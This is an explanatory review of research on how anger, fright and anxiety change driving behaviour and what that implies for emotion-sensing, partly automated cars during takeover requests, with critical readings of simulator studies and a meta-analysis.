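# Driver emotion, aggressive driving and the safety of automated driving

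## What driver emotion, driving style and takeover mean

Driver emotion research studies how anger, fear and other feelings change the way people drive. Some researchers also want cars to estimate what the driver feels and act on the estimate. Braun, Weber and Alt (2021), who worked at BMW and two German universities, reviewed this work in *Affective Automotive User Interfaces*. They argued for it on road safety grounds, because a car that responds to the driver's emotions might prevent some dangerous driving. The idea also applies to automated driving, because the driver of a partly automated car sometimes has to take back control at short notice, whatever their mood.

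Suppose a car is driving itself on a motorway, and its system allows the driver to look away from the road. The driver gets into a quarrel on the phone and is furious by the end of the call. Roadworks ahead close a lane in a way the car's software cannot handle, so the car is about to ask the driver to take over. The software has rated the driver as probably angry, based on recordings of the driver's face and voice from a cabin camera and microphone. Should the car do anything with that rating? It could ask earlier, slow down first, change the wording of the request, or ignore the rating.

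### Anger, fear and the circumplex

Researchers describe emotions either by naming them or by placing them on scales. *Driving Anger, Aberrant Driving Behaviors, and Road Crash Risk* names anger and describes it as a state of annoyance, fury or rage that usually comes with tense muscles and arousal of the autonomic nervous system, which governs heart rate and sweating. Sensors might pick up these bodily changes. Fear is the response to a threat. Fright is sudden fear of a danger that is already there, such as a lorry swerving into the lane, while anxiety is unease about something that may happen. In *From Psychological Stress to the Emotions*, Lazarus (1993) used the term "core relational themes" for what a person takes a situation to imply for their own welfare. In those terms, anger starts from a perceived offence and fright from a perceived danger.

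Emotions can be described on two scales: valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion is, and arousal, which is how activated or calm the person is. In *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, Russell (1980) set the two scales at right angles and argued that emotion words fall around a circle, with pleasure at 0°, excitement at 45°, arousal at 90°, distress at 135°, displeasure at 180°, depression at 225°, sleepiness at 270° and relaxation at 315°. On a circle of radius one, an emotion at angle θ has valence cos θ and arousal sin θ. Excitement and distress therefore have the same arousal, about 0.71, but opposite valences, about 0.71 and −0.71.

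Software that outputs only valence and arousal can barely distinguish an angry driver from a frightened one, though the two may need quite different treatment. When Russell had 36 students sort 28 emotion words into eight categories, "angry" and "afraid" came out almost side by side, both unpleasant and highly aroused. Russell also discussed a dimension running from dominance to submissiveness, and others that seemed to him to concern an emotion's causes or consequences rather than the feeling itself. Causes and consequences are secondary in a theory of feeling but matter a great deal to car designers, who want to predict what the driver will do next.

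Russell also observed that emotion words have fuzzy edges, so a given state belongs to "anger" to some degree between 0 and 1. This degree is easy to confuse with a recognition program's score. A score of 0.7 for anger usually measures confidence in the label, which can be high even when the driver is only mildly irritated.

Applied research mostly uses emotion categories, especially anger, because experimenters can induce and detect a named emotion more easily than a point on a continuous scale, as Braun and colleagues explain. Researchers use the dimensional view mainly as a rule of thumb, and many assume that people drive best with medium arousal and fairly positive feelings. This rule extends the Yerkes–Dodson law of 1908, under which performance peaks at medium arousal. The rule predicts nearly the same performance for angry and frightened drivers, which is a reason to test the two emotions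 separately.

### State and trait, style and skill

State anger is the anger a driver feels at a given moment, and trait driving anger is a lasting tendency to become angry while driving. *Situational (state) anger and driving* (Abdu, Shinar and Meiran, 2012) traces the distinction to the psychologists Cattell and Scheier, who drew it for anxiety in 1961. Researchers commonly measure the trait with the Driving Anger Scale, a questionnaire. *The Path to Driving Aggression and Crash Risk* describes its long version, which has 33 items about provocations such as slow driving, discourtesy and hostile gestures.

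All of those provocations happen in traffic, so the scale doesn't cover a quarrel on the phone. The driver in the example may score very low on it and still be furious, while a person with a high score may be calm on an empty road. The difference matters in practice because a car's software could estimate the trait over months but has to estimate the state on the spot. Abdu and colleagues add a political reason to study the state. The public would hardly accept a rule that denied licences to people with angry temperaments, but if state anger changes driving, authorities can try to remove some of its causes.

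Driving style is a person's habitual way of driving, while driving skill is the ability to control the car and react to hazards. In Science Serving Society's *Driver Behavior* (1991), a book chapter, the traffic safety researcher Leonard Evans contrasts what the driver "can do" with what the driver "in fact does do". He considered this one of the most central distinctions in traffic safety because driving is self-paced. Drivers set their own level of difficulty, and a more skilful driver may use the extra skill to go faster.

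Evans concluded from this that laboratories, simulators and instrumented cars can measure what drivers are able to do, but not what they choose to do on a real road. If that is right, it counts against much of the experimental work on anger, which looks for changes in choice. Abdu and colleagues evidently disagree, since they treat the decision to stop or go at a yellow light in a simulator as a measure of risk taking. Drivers in a simulator do make a real choice, but they risk neither injury nor the loss of their licence, so the size of any effect is less trustworthy than its direction.

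In *A review of research on driving styles and road safety*, Sagberg, Selpi and colleagues (2015) found that most definitions of driving style imply conscious choice. They dropped that condition and defined a style as a "habitual way of driving" characteristic of a driver or group, which includes habits the driver no longer notices. They still required the behaviour to recur across trips, so one fast, angry drive through roadworks is not evidence of an aggressive style. The driver may usually be careful, and a record of their usual style would help software detect the change.

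### Aggressive driving, risky driving, haste and error

Aggressive driving has no generally accepted definition. Abdu and colleagues quote a much-cited one from David Shinar, a co-author of the anger experiment above: "a syndrome of frustration-driven instrumental behaviors". This definition covers inconsiderate or annoying conduct towards other drivers, such as tailgating, flashing lights and honking. It also covers deliberate dangerous driving that saves time at the expense of others, such as running red lights, weaving, or obstructing another car's path.

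*Understanding Aggressive Driving and Ways to Reduce It* (Finley, Hanson and Green, 2023), a review for Montana's transport department, compares definitions of aggressive driving and finds that they differ over intent. The psychologists Dula and Geller require an intention to harm. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American road safety body, also accepts deliberate disregard for safety. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's 2004 definition leaves out motive and counts combinations of moving traffic offences that endanger people or property. Shinar excludes speeding on its own, because a speeding driver may not be targeting or obstructing anyone. The choice of definition greatly affects statistics, and a count that includes every speeding driver is a poor measure of anger. A workable compromise is to call driving aggressive when it is deliberate and intimidates or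 endangers others.

Risky driving raises the chance of a crash but is not intended to harm anyone. *Introducing a multivariate model for predicting driving performance* (Roidl, Siebert and colleagues, 2013) uses Shinar's contrast between a "cold" state, in which a driver speeds or cuts corners to get somewhere, and a "hot" state, in which the driver becomes aggressive toward other people. Both can involve tailgating and running red lights. Haste is hurried driving under time pressure or impatience, with or without anger. It can become what Shinar calls instrumental aggression, in which the driver pushes others aside to get ahead, as opposed to hostile aggression, which vents anger and gains no time. Sagberg and colleagues point out that a honk can be either kind, since it may hurry along a driver who has missed the green light or punish one for something already done. Errors, unlike these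 behaviors, are unintentional.

A driver who crosses a junction just after the light has turned red may want to block somebody who cut in earlier, enjoy the risk, be late for a train, or not have seen the light. These crossings look the same to an observer, but the four drivers will probably behave differently at the next junction. A remedy that helps one of them may also do nothing for another. For example, calming speech is of little use to a driver who did not see the light.

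### Automation levels and the steps of a takeover

The engineering body SAE International defines six levels of automation in its standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 0 the human does all the driving. At Level 1 the system controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both while the human supervises. The driver in the example is using Level 3, conditional automation, in which the system drives without supervision within set conditions but may prompt the human to take over. A Level 4 system also drives within set conditions, but can bring the car to safety without human help. A Level 5 system can drive wherever a human could.

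At Level 3, the driver need not watch the road but has to stay "receptive", meaning ready to notice a takeover request and respond to it. FAME's *Level 3* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated mobility, extends this duty to relevant failures elsewhere in the vehicle, which may occur without a request. SAE International (2016) specified that the system can keep driving for "at least several seconds" after its request. In that time, the driver has to stop any other activity and take over the driving, which involves several steps.

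A takeover begins with a request, given as a sound, a light or a vibration, which the driver has to notice. The driver then has to turn their attention back to the road. Looking up is quick, but working out which lanes are free and who is closing from behind takes longer, and a driver can stare at the traffic while still thinking about a quarrel. Meanwhile, the driver moves their hands to the wheel and their feet to the pedals. They then have to choose a manoeuvre, such as braking behind a queue or moving into an open lane, and carry it out while keeping the car stable. These steps overlap, and people sometimes grab the wheel before they understand the scene.

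Researchers measure both takeover time, which is how soon the driver acts after a takeover request, and takeover quality, which is how smoothly and safely the driver acts. One common measure of quality is time to collision, the seconds until two road users would collide if neither changed speed or path. For two cars in the same lane, it equals the gap divided by the closing speed, so a gap of 60 metres that shrinks by 20 metres per second leaves three seconds. Another is jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, which is high when a driver brakes suddenly. An angry driver might in principle take over quickly but badly, by grabbing the wheel at once and forcing a way into the next lane. Takeover experiments that report only reaction time therefore don't show how smoothly or safely the driver took over.

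### Three uses for an emotion estimate, and what each needs

In the example, the car estimates the driver's emotion to judge whether they are ready to take over. Braun and colleagues suggest that a car might calm its driver before a takeover request, for instance when a conversation, a game or a film has absorbed them emotionally. To be useful, the estimate would have to add to the information the car already has. Driver monitoring systems, the in-car sensors and software that European rules now require in some form, are designed to detect drowsiness and distraction. If a camera already shows that the driver is looking away from the road, the car has a reason to request a takeover earlier, and the cause of the distraction may not matter.

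An affect-aware system could also adapt the car to its driver over a longer period, during manual or automated driving. It might change the timing of warnings, the tone of a voice assistant or the distance to the car in front. A slow estimate of the driver's emotion may be good enough for this, since the adjustment can take minutes. Traits and driving style also matter, because a following distance that reassures one passenger may irritate another.

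Predicting what other drivers will do is different, because an automated car has no camera in their cabins and has to rely on how their cars move. Sagberg and colleagues warn that jerky driving can reflect aggression, hurry, inattention or just the way a person has learned to use the pedals. They consider extreme tailgating a more specific sign of aggression, though even that may reflect impatience rather than hostility. It may also be unnecessary to label a driver angry. If a car has cut in twice in the last minute, those two moves may predict a third just as well without a guess about the driver's feelings.

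Any of these uses can make roads safer only if four conditions are all met, so strong evidence for some of them is not enough. First, emotion must change behaviour in a way that designers can anticipate. Second, the change must affect crash risk, since a driver who accelerates a little harder when angry may be no more likely to crash. Third, the car must be able to measure the emotion, or infer it from outside, while there is still time to act. Fourth, a better action must be available in response to that estimate.

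The last link, from the emotion estimate to the car's response, gets the least attention. An estimate is useful only if it changes what the car should do. If the safest policy at the roadworks is to slow down early and give every driver the longest possible notice, the car should do so for calm drivers too, and even a perfect anger estimate adds nothing. The estimate becomes useful if the extra caution has a drawback, such as needless braking in fast traffic, that is acceptable only when the driver is angry. A wrong estimate can also do harm: if the car mistakes concentration for anger, a voice urging calm may irritate the driver a few seconds before they have to take the wheel.

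## How anger changes driving in experiments

### Why anger can make a risk look smaller

In *Fear, anger, and risk*, Lerner and Keltner (2001) found that angry people made optimistic estimates of risk and preferred risky options, while fearful people made pessimistic estimates and preferred safe ones. This held whether people already felt the emotion or the researchers had induced it. The findings give some reason to suspect that an angry driver who pulls out in front of a lorry doesn't see much danger, rather than having decided that the danger is worth it.

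Their explanation is based on appraisals, the judgements about a situation that go with an emotion. Angry people are usually sure of what happened and feel able to do something about it, whereas frightened people are unsure what will happen and feel little control over it. These judgements can then affect unrelated decisions. Han, Lerner and Keltner (2007) applied the same idea to shoppers in *Feelings and Consumer Decision Making*, where an emotion left over from an earlier situation can influence what people choose. Similarly, a driver who has just argued on the phone might judge a gap in traffic with more confidence because they are still angry.

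Lerner and Keltner found that the size of the effects depended on how certain and in control people felt, and that the sense of control statistically explained part of the link between emotion and judgement. Angry people's estimates of risk were also closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people. This is a problem for software that reports only valence and arousal, because these two measures clearly separate anger from happiness but barely separate it from fear.

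Some driving research supports this account. In *Focusing on appraisals* (2013), the effects of anger and fear on perceived driving risk shrank or disappeared when people reappraised how certain the situation was, how much control they had or who was responsible. This is evidence about how people judge risk, and a person can rate a manoeuvre as safe without attempting it. The account's claims about fear have weaker support in driving, because Jeon, Walker and Yim (2014), in *Effects of specific emotions on subjective judgment, driving performance, and perceived workload*, found no significant effect of fear on judgement or driving.

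If the account is right, anger should mainly affect drivers' choices, such as how fast to go or whether to stop at a light. The account gives no particular reason to expect clumsy steering or slow braking.

### Fifteen men and seventy-five yellow lights

Abdu and colleagues measured both kinds of behaviour in one experiment. They recruited 16 male students aged 22 to 27 and lost one man's data to a computer failure. Each man drove the same simulated city route twice, one to three days apart. Before one drive he spent ten minutes reliving and writing about an event that had made him so angry he "wanted to explode". Before the other he did the same with an event that had not affected him emotionally. Half the recruits had the angry session first. Because each man was compared with himself, differences in temperament between drivers could not produce the result, and even a small sample could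 reveal a large effect.

The men drove a 12.3 km route in heavy traffic, and the experimenters told them to keep to 50 km/h. At five of the 17 junctions, the light turned yellow when the car was about 50 metres away, so the driver had to choose between braking and carrying on. A parked car pulled out six times, and a pedestrian walked quickly into the road from between parked cars five times. These events left the driver little to decide and tested how fast he reacted.

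| Average per drive | Angry | Neutral | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow lights crossed, out of 5 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.003 |
| Speed, km/h | 46.60 | 45.93 | 0.08 |
| Pedestrians hit, out of 5 | 3.27 | 3.73 | 0.19 |
| Collisions with cars pulling out, out of 6 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Abdu and colleagues made four comparisons and accepted only p-values below 0.0125, because one result might otherwise look significant by chance. Only the yellow-light comparison met this threshold. They concluded that state anger changes drivers' style by making them take more risks, but does not impair their skill in emergencies.

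The effect on yellow lights is large in relative terms but involves very few events. Fifteen drivers with five lights each make 75 decisions per condition, and the averages work out to nine crossings when angry and one when neutral. The paper's text states that angry drivers crossed "most" of the yellow lights, but its table shows that they stopped at 66 of the 75. With nine crossings, the standard deviation of 0.83 is possible only if six or seven of the men crossed at least once, so at least eight of the fifteen stopped at every light, angry or not.

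Abdu and colleagues considered whether the angry drivers crossed simply because they were going faster and had less time to stop, but could not recover each car's speed at the moment the light changed. The difference in average speed is too small to explain the crossings, unless the angry men sped up specifically near junctions. A car covers 50 metres in 3.92 seconds at 45.93 km/h and in 3.86 seconds at 46.60 km/h.

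Why they crossed is less clear. The appraisal account implies that the crossing seemed safer to them. Abdu and colleagues speculated instead that anger weakens self-restraint, in which case a driver may recognize the risk and cross anyway. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the researchers recorded what the drivers did and how they felt, but not how dangerous they thought the crossing was. This matters in practice because a warning about cross traffic could help a driver who has underestimated the risk but may not help one who recognizes it and crosses anyway.

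Of the conclusion's two claims, the one about skill has weaker support. The men hit about 65% of the pedestrians when angry and about 75% when neutral. As Abdu and colleagues point out, they nearly always braked, but mostly too late. A test that people usually fail even when calm is poorly suited to detecting a further decline.

Anger may also have impaired the men's driving. Those who had their angry session first hit an average of 4.43 pedestrians during it, while those who had already driven the route in a neutral mood hit 2.25 when angry. Practice could explain the difference, because the pedestrians stepped out in the same order both times. But testing order had no such effect on the neutral drives, and Abdu and colleagues suggest that anger used up attention the men needed on an unfamiliar route. With only seven drivers in one group and eight in the other, this is weak evidence against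 the idea that anger leaves driving skill unaffected.

### Gaps, braking and attention

Other experiments support the finding about choices. In *Simulating the effect of different lighting conditions on left-turn driving behavior* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2022), 32 drivers turned left across oncoming traffic in a simulator. Half of them first watched five-minute films meant to anger them, shot from the driver's viewpoint, in which a car cut in without signalling and then deliberately blocked the road for about three minutes. The angry drivers accepted gaps of 5.06 seconds on average, against 5.97 seconds for the others. The oncoming cars were travelling at 30 km/h, so the difference was about 7.6 metres of road.

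The control group watched no film, so some of the effect may come from watching a tense film rather than from anger. Each participant drove once by day and once at night, and the degrees of freedom in the analysis imply that He and colleagues treated these 64 drives as if they came from 64 different people. Counting them this way makes the result look more certain than it is.

*Situational driving anger, driving performance*, from City University of Hong Kong and Tsinghua University, has a better design on this point because each of its 24 drivers drove once angry and once in a neutral mood. When angry, they tended to choose to drive faster, follow more closely and accept shorter gaps in left turns. They also braked later and harder when lanes merged. The late braking could be another risky choice, by drivers who saw the other car and didn't want to give way, or they could have noticed the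 car late.

Some evidence suggests that angry drivers notice hazards late. In *Focused on the source of anger*, Técher cites a 2014 experiment by Jallais and colleagues, in which people who were angry about something unrelated to driving took longer to find the elements of a pictured road scene. The task did not involve choosing between a safe and a risky option. Técher also cites a simulator experiment by Stephens, Trawley and colleagues, *Drivers display anger-congruent attention to potential traffic hazards*. They put 12 drivers through a drive meant to provoke anger and another 12 through one that was not. All 24 then made the same neutral drive, in which cars emerged from driveways and pedestrians stepped into the road. The angry group took longer to react to unexpected hazards, and the researchers thought that these drivers had processed the events more superficially.

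Steinhauser, Leist and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Effects of emotions on driving behavior* that the effects are highly task-specific, and neither result above shows that angry people react slowly in general. They used music and personal memories to put drivers into a lasting state of anger, happiness or calm, then gave them braking, accelerating and tracking tasks of varying difficulty. Some effects were direct, such as more aggressive driving. Others depended on the task's demands on attention, and in some cases emotion even reduced the usual loss of performance from doing two things at once. Their result also suggests that earlier experiments may disagree because some methods of inducing an emotion distract drivers more than others.

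Distraction might be the main problem in monotonous driving. In *The influence of driver's mood on car following and glance behaviour*, Zimasa, Jamson and Henson (2019) assigned 40 drivers to a neutral, happy, sad or angry mood and asked them to follow a car at a constant distance. The lead car's speed rose and fell between 50 and 60 mph about every 33 seconds, so drivers whose attention drifted would fail to match it. The angry group listened to Holst's "Mars" and Mussorgsky's "Night on Bald Mountain" while thinking of matching events in their own lives, and the music continued quietly during the drive.

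The sad and angry groups drove most dangerously, although sadness is a low-arousal state and anger a high-arousal one. Confidence is therefore very unlikely to explain both results. Zimasa and colleagues attributed the dangerous driving to mind wandering, and in some cases questions asked during the drive returned drivers' attention to the road. So anger probably affects driving in at least two ways, by making risky options more acceptable and by occupying the driver's thoughts. The first effect appears mostly at yellow lights, and the second when following a car on a dull road.

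### How angry the drivers were

Few of these drivers were furious. In Abdu and colleagues' study, the men's anger averaged only 3.93 on a scale from 1 to 10 after they relived an event that had once enraged them. Ethical limits and the artificial setting make real rage hard to study, and researchers disagree about how more intense anger affects driving.

In the first of their two simulator studies, Roidl and colleagues showed 74 drivers a short film clip, either an upsetting one from *Schindler's List* or a neutral one from *All the President's Men*. Anger ratings averaged 3.69 after the upsetting clip and 0.74 after the neutral one, but by the first stretch of road the groups were indistinguishable, at 0.94 and 0.82. Roidl and colleagues then analyzed the two groups together. Drivers who reported more anger during the drive drove faster and accelerated harder, but their anger did not significantly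 predict speeding violations or lateral acceleration, which measures how hard a car corners or swerves.

In the second study, the researchers used traffic events instead of films to annoy 80 new participants. Roadworks on a rural road held them up for two minutes, and a very slow car delayed them for about as long. Another car braked suddenly in front of them, and they came across a poorly secured hole in a bend. After each event, the simulator recorded their driving on 2.2 km of standard road. This time, reported anger predicted all four measures. Each extra point on the five-point anger scale was associated with driving 2.4 km/h faster and speeding on a further 5.6% of the measured road.

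Anger was somewhat stronger in the second study, which led Roidl and colleagues to suggest that anger may have to reach a certain level before driving becomes risky. Average anger in that study was still only 1.65 out of 5. The studies also differed in their roads and questionnaire timing, so the threshold is a guess.

Both results are correlations, despite the laboratory setting. The first study had no experimental contrast left once the film's effect faded, and the second had none because all 80 drivers met the same four obstacles. Someone who likes to drive fast may resent a slow car more and also speed up more once it has gone. Roidl and colleagues adjusted for how much people cared about driving, as well as for sex, mileage and trait anger, but did not measure how hurried they were. The participants also rated their emotions after the whole drive, with photographs as reminders, and some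 may have inferred their anger from how they remembered driving. Anger wasn't the strongest predictor. In the second study, men drove 6.3 km/h faster than women with the same anger ratings, and the model associates a difference that large with more than two and a half points of anger.

*Am I Really Angry?* (Wang and Jeon, 2023) later found almost the reverse of a threshold in an experiment that assigned 30 young drivers to low, medium or high anger. Drivers in the low group sped and did not recognise that they were angry. Those in the other two groups seem to have controlled their speed better, perhaps because they knew they were angry and compensated. Angry drivers were generally worse at steering and lane keeping, which is further evidence that anger affects driving skill.

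The groups were small, and the idea that the angrier drivers compensated is an interpretation. If it is correct, a warning from an emotion-sensing car would most help drivers who are mildly irritated without knowing it, but mild irritation is presumably the hardest to detect from a face or voice. Enraged drivers would be easier to detect, but they might already know they are angry.

### Anger from a memory, a film or the road

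Almost all of this evidence depends on anger that experimenters induced, and the main methods have different weaknesses. Asking drivers to relive an angry memory gives strong control, because the experimenter can use the same procedure before the same drive. It also resembles a quarrel on the phone, where the offender is somewhere else. But drivers then have no offender to tailgate or block, so the method can reveal general risk taking but will miss most retaliation. Participants who have just spent ten minutes writing about their anger may also guess what the experimenter expects of them.

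Induced anger fades. In Abdu and colleagues' experiment, the difference in anger between the two sessions had shrunk by about three quarters after 18 minutes of driving. Roidl and colleagues' film lost its effect almost at once, and they suggested that the change of setting had wiped out the emotion or that people enjoyed the simulator. The traffic films used by He and colleagues had a more lasting effect. Anger rose from 3.25 to 6.06 on a seven-point scale and was still 4.09 after the drive. Zimasa and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving the music on, but the music itself may have distracted the drivers.

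Heart recordings can show that an attempt to make drivers angry had some physical effect. *A Driving Simulator Study of Young Driver's Behavior under Angry Emotion* (2019) used them to check its films on 12 drivers. The recordings are better evidence of arousal than of anger, because a frightening film would also change the heartbeat.

Provoking people in traffic makes an experiment more realistic but makes it harder to identify why their driving changes. At the University of Surrey, researchers had 96 drivers make two simulated urban drives. On the first drive, half of them were under time pressure while oncoming traffic and a slow vehicle ahead kept them far below their preferred speed. The second drive had new events and no such provocation. The provoked drivers still differed from the control group in speed and lane position, approached hazards less cautiously and attempted more dangerous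 overtaking. Their anger had risen, and it seems to have affected their driving even in situations that did not cause it. Frustration or a wish to make up lost time might also have had this effect, and the experiment cannot fully separate these from anger.

A car that tries to work out a driver's mood from the surrounding traffic may miss anger caused by earlier events. A driver who overtakes badly on a clear road may still be reacting to a slow van from ten minutes before.

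Experiments have not yet settled whether the source of anger makes a difference. Técher's examples suggest that anger can slow people's responses whether it arises inside or outside traffic. Roidl and colleagues proposed that anger predicts worse driving whatever its source, because its links with speed and acceleration were about equally strong in their two studies. Their data cannot really support this, because the film-induced anger had gone before the first measurements, and much of the anger drivers reported on the road may have come from the slow car in front of them. Both studies may therefore have measured anger at traffic.

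Memories and films are therefore reasonable substitutes for anger provoked by traffic when testing whether an angry mood makes people accept more risk. They are poorly suited to studying hostile acts against a particular driver, and they probably lead researchers to underestimate how long anger lasts when traffic keeps provoking it.

### The pooled estimate

The most useful overall numbers come from *The relationship between aggressive driving and driver performance* (Su, Woodman and colleagues, 2023), a systematic review with a meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies into one estimate. The researchers screened 2,412 pieces of literature and kept 34 studies with 1,731 participants in total. Road Safety GB's *Aggressive drivers ‘putting other road users at risk’* (2023) instead described the work as a single simulator experiment in which some participants recalled angry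 memories.

Each estimate used only some of the 34 studies. Across eight of them, with 639 participants, aggressive driving was 5.32 km/h faster than driving in the control groups (95% confidence interval 3.27 to 7.37 km/h). For a car travelling at 50 km/h, speeding up by that much adds about 22% to the braking distance, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

The estimate for driving errors rests on five studies with just 136 participants. Su and colleagues report "2.51 times more" errors, with an interval from 1.32 to 3.71. Dinerstein, in *How Road Rage Affects Your Driving ... and Self-Driving Cars of the Future*, reads the figure as 2.51 additional errors. This seems the likelier meaning because the interval extends equally far on either side of the estimate, which is typical of a difference between two averages and unusual for a ratio. How serious an increase of 2.51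 errors is depends on how many errors the control drivers made and on what each study counted as an error.

A confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average, not the spread between individual experiments, which can be much wider. Abdu and colleagues, for example, found a speed difference of 0.67 km/h, though they had told the men to keep to 50 km/h, which left them less room to speed up. According to Dinerstein, the review's definition of aggressive driving covered intentional endangerment driven by anger or frustration or used "as a calculated means to an end", so the 5.32 km/h applies to aggressive driving with or without anger. Where researchers identified aggressive drivers by their behaviour, some of the extra speed may result from that selection.

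Su and colleagues hope their figures could help build an in-car monitor for aggressive driving, but a difference between group averages is far from enough for that. The difference is smaller than the gap between men and women in Roidl and colleagues' second study, so a monitor that detected only high speed would flag many calm drivers who always drive fast and miss angry ones who normally drive slowly.

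## How fright, anxiety and haste change driving

In a simulator experiment at Leuphana University in Germany, angry drivers sped up after the event that had annoyed them, while frightened drivers braked hard and slowed down. Anxious drivers changed little at first but sped up further down the road. Detecting only that a driver is upset would therefore not be enough to predict whether they will speed up or slow down. *Determinants of Emotional Experiences in Traffic Situations* (Roidl, 2013) gives the full results, and Roidl, Frehse and Höger published the experiment as a journal article in 2014.

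### Four events on a country road

Roidl had 79 people, mainly students, drive about 17 km of simulated country road and told them all to imagine they were late for work. A slow car and roadworks delayed them, while a car that braked dangerously and an obstacle in the road threatened their safety. Only the slow car and the braking car gave them another driver to blame. Some participants met milder versions, such as a shorter wait or an obstacle beside the road.

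After the drive, participants chose up to three emotions for each event from a list of 16 and rated their strength from 1 to 5. Anger averaged 2.13 when another driver was involved and 1.11 otherwise, and contempt was also stronger when there was another driver to blame. At the obstacle, anger averaged only 0.40, while fright reached 2.43. Anxiety was also strongest there, although it averaged no more than 1.08. The milder versions of the events made participants about as angry as the full ones, and Roidl suggests this was because having to wait at all was enough to anger them.

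Roidl recorded driving over the first 500 metres after each event and over the next 2 km, where nothing happened. The table lists the main significant results as standardised regression coefficients. A coefficient of 0 means no link, and values further from 0 mean a stronger one. The analysis controlled for gender, experience, how much people cared about driving, and their general tendency to anger or anxiety.

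| Emotion | First 500 m | Next 2 km |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | Higher speed (0.28), stronger acceleration (0.27), more lateral acceleration (0.30) | More lateral acceleration (0.22), more speeding (0.31) |
| Contempt | Higher speed (0.23) | More speeding (0.27) |
| Fright | Lower speed (−0.24), harder braking (0.46), more lateral acceleration (0.50) | Nothing significant |
| Anxiety | Nothing significant | Higher speed (0.21), more lateral acceleration (0.30), more speeding (0.26) |

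Roidl concludes that anger raised speed for two kilometres beyond the event. The right-hand column shows no speed effect for anger because, except for speeding, it shows only what an emotion added to differences already present in the first 500 metres. Angry drivers were already faster in that stretch and stayed faster afterwards. Early speed strongly predicted later speed, with a coefficient of 0.72, so anger's early effect of 0.28 added 0.28 × 0.72, or about 0.20, to its effect on later speed. Including the non-significant direct effect of 0.08 brings the total back to 0.28.

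The recording stopped after 2.5 km, or a little under two minutes at 80 km/h, so the experiment cannot show when the effects of anger and anxiety ended.

The evidence that fright affects braking is much stronger than the evidence that it affects speed. The regression for speed just after the obstacle explained only about 10% of the variation and was not significant as a whole. It is also uncertain whether fright caused the hard braking, since a driver who noticed the obstacle late had to brake hard and may have been frightened by the near miss. Roidl acknowledges that the obstacle, the driver's own braking or both could have caused the fright. The emotions are also hard to compare because Roidl analysed fright and anxiety only after the obstacle, and anger and contempt only after the other three events.

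### A scare and a lingering worry

*Fear and Anger induce drivers to speed*, Leuphana University's press release about the experiment, says that drivers slowed down briefly after a scare and then sped up, often beyond the speed limit. The data support this sequence only loosely. Fright predicted the slowing and anxiety predicted the speeding, but the two emotions were only weakly correlated (0.20, not significant), so many of the drivers who slowed down were probably not the ones who later sped.

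In *Are Anxiety and Fear Separable Emotions in Driving?*, Barnard and Chapman tested whether fear depends on the danger or on the person. They showed 57 people video clips filmed from the driver's seat and had them continuously rate how afraid they would be. In the last part of the clips, fear averaged 1.97 out of 9 when nothing happened, 2.47 after a hazard and 7.76 after a crash. People with a generally anxious temperament gave much the same ratings as everyone else. This suggests that fear depends mostly on what happens on the road, at least for people who are only watching. Barnard and Chapman had advised people with a history of anxiety disorders not to take part, so the result may not hold for them.

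Fright also weakens when the same danger returns. *The Novelty Appraisal of the Feeling of Risk in Vehicles* (Zhang, Jipp and Ihme, 2022) analysed how 18 drivers in a simulator reacted when cars swerved towards them from the opposite lane three times, about a minute apart. With each repetition, the drivers' pupils widened less and their skin conductance rose less in the ten seconds after the swerve, but their heart rate showed no such trend. The analysis did not cover braking, so the drivers may have braked just as hard the third time.

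It is harder to explain why anxious drivers sped up. According to the appraisal account, fearful people see more risk, so they should drive more carefully. Roidl's explanation is that anxious drivers were still thinking about the obstacle and paid less attention to the road. This distraction could explain erratic steering and failure to notice the speedometer, but it doesn't obviously make people drive faster.

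The instruction to hurry may have contributed. Barnard and Chapman describe a computer experiment by Schmidt-Daffy (2013) in which people drove along a simple road where a deer might appear, and lost money if they hit it or took too long. Poor visibility made them more anxious only when the computer fixed their speed. When they could choose their speed, the conflict between the two penalties raised their anxiety. Drivers who are free to slow down can respond to danger that way, but if they are already late, slowing down makes them later. Roidl's anxious drivers were in a similar position, and some may have been making up time lost at the obstacle.

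People with lasting anxiety about driving may drive more cautiously. In *Characteristics of Anxiety while Driving and Anxious Drivers*, Matsuura (2009) surveyed 978 Japanese drivers renewing their licences. Those with a clean or nearly clean record reported more anxiety than those with recent offences or accidents, but the latter group was also younger and more often male, which may explain part of the difference. Earlier studies that Matsuura reviews disagree on whether anxious drivers have more accidents, fewer or about the same number. Anxiety can make people drive slowly and obey the rules, but it can also make them hesitate or miscalculate.

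### Hard braking and the car behind

Hard braking protects a frightened driver if the obstacle is close, but it can endanger the driver behind. Roidl did not study following traffic, though simple mechanics shows how large this danger can be. In one example, two cars are travelling at 80 km/h (22.2 m/s), and the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s².

If the first driver brakes at 8 m/s², the first car stops in about 31 metres. The second car covers 33 metres before its driver reacts and another 41 metres while braking, for a total of 74 metres. The second driver therefore needs a gap of about 44 metres, or two seconds, to avoid a collision. If the first driver brakes at 4 m/s², a gap of about 14 metres is enough, but the first car needs 62 metres to stop. A driver following one second behind, at 22 metres, would hit the first car in the hard stop but not in the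 gentle one.

If the obstacle is 40 metres away, the first driver has to brake hard or steer around it, whatever the risk of being hit from behind. If it is 100 metres away, or turns out to be a shadow, braking that hard adds danger without any benefit. Fright could lead drivers to brake harder than they need to. The frightened drivers' higher lateral acceleration is also a concern, because a swerve on a two-lane road may take a car into oncoming traffic, though some of that acceleration may simply have come from steering around the obstacle.

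### Fear without an obstacle

In the experiment by Jeon and colleagues, 70 students drove no worse when afraid. This seems to conflict with Roidl's results, but the two experiments studied different kinds of fear. Jeon and colleagues induced fear before the drive, so it was closer to a mood than to a reaction to something on the road. They also counted driving errors, and a few seconds of hard braking would barely affect the count.

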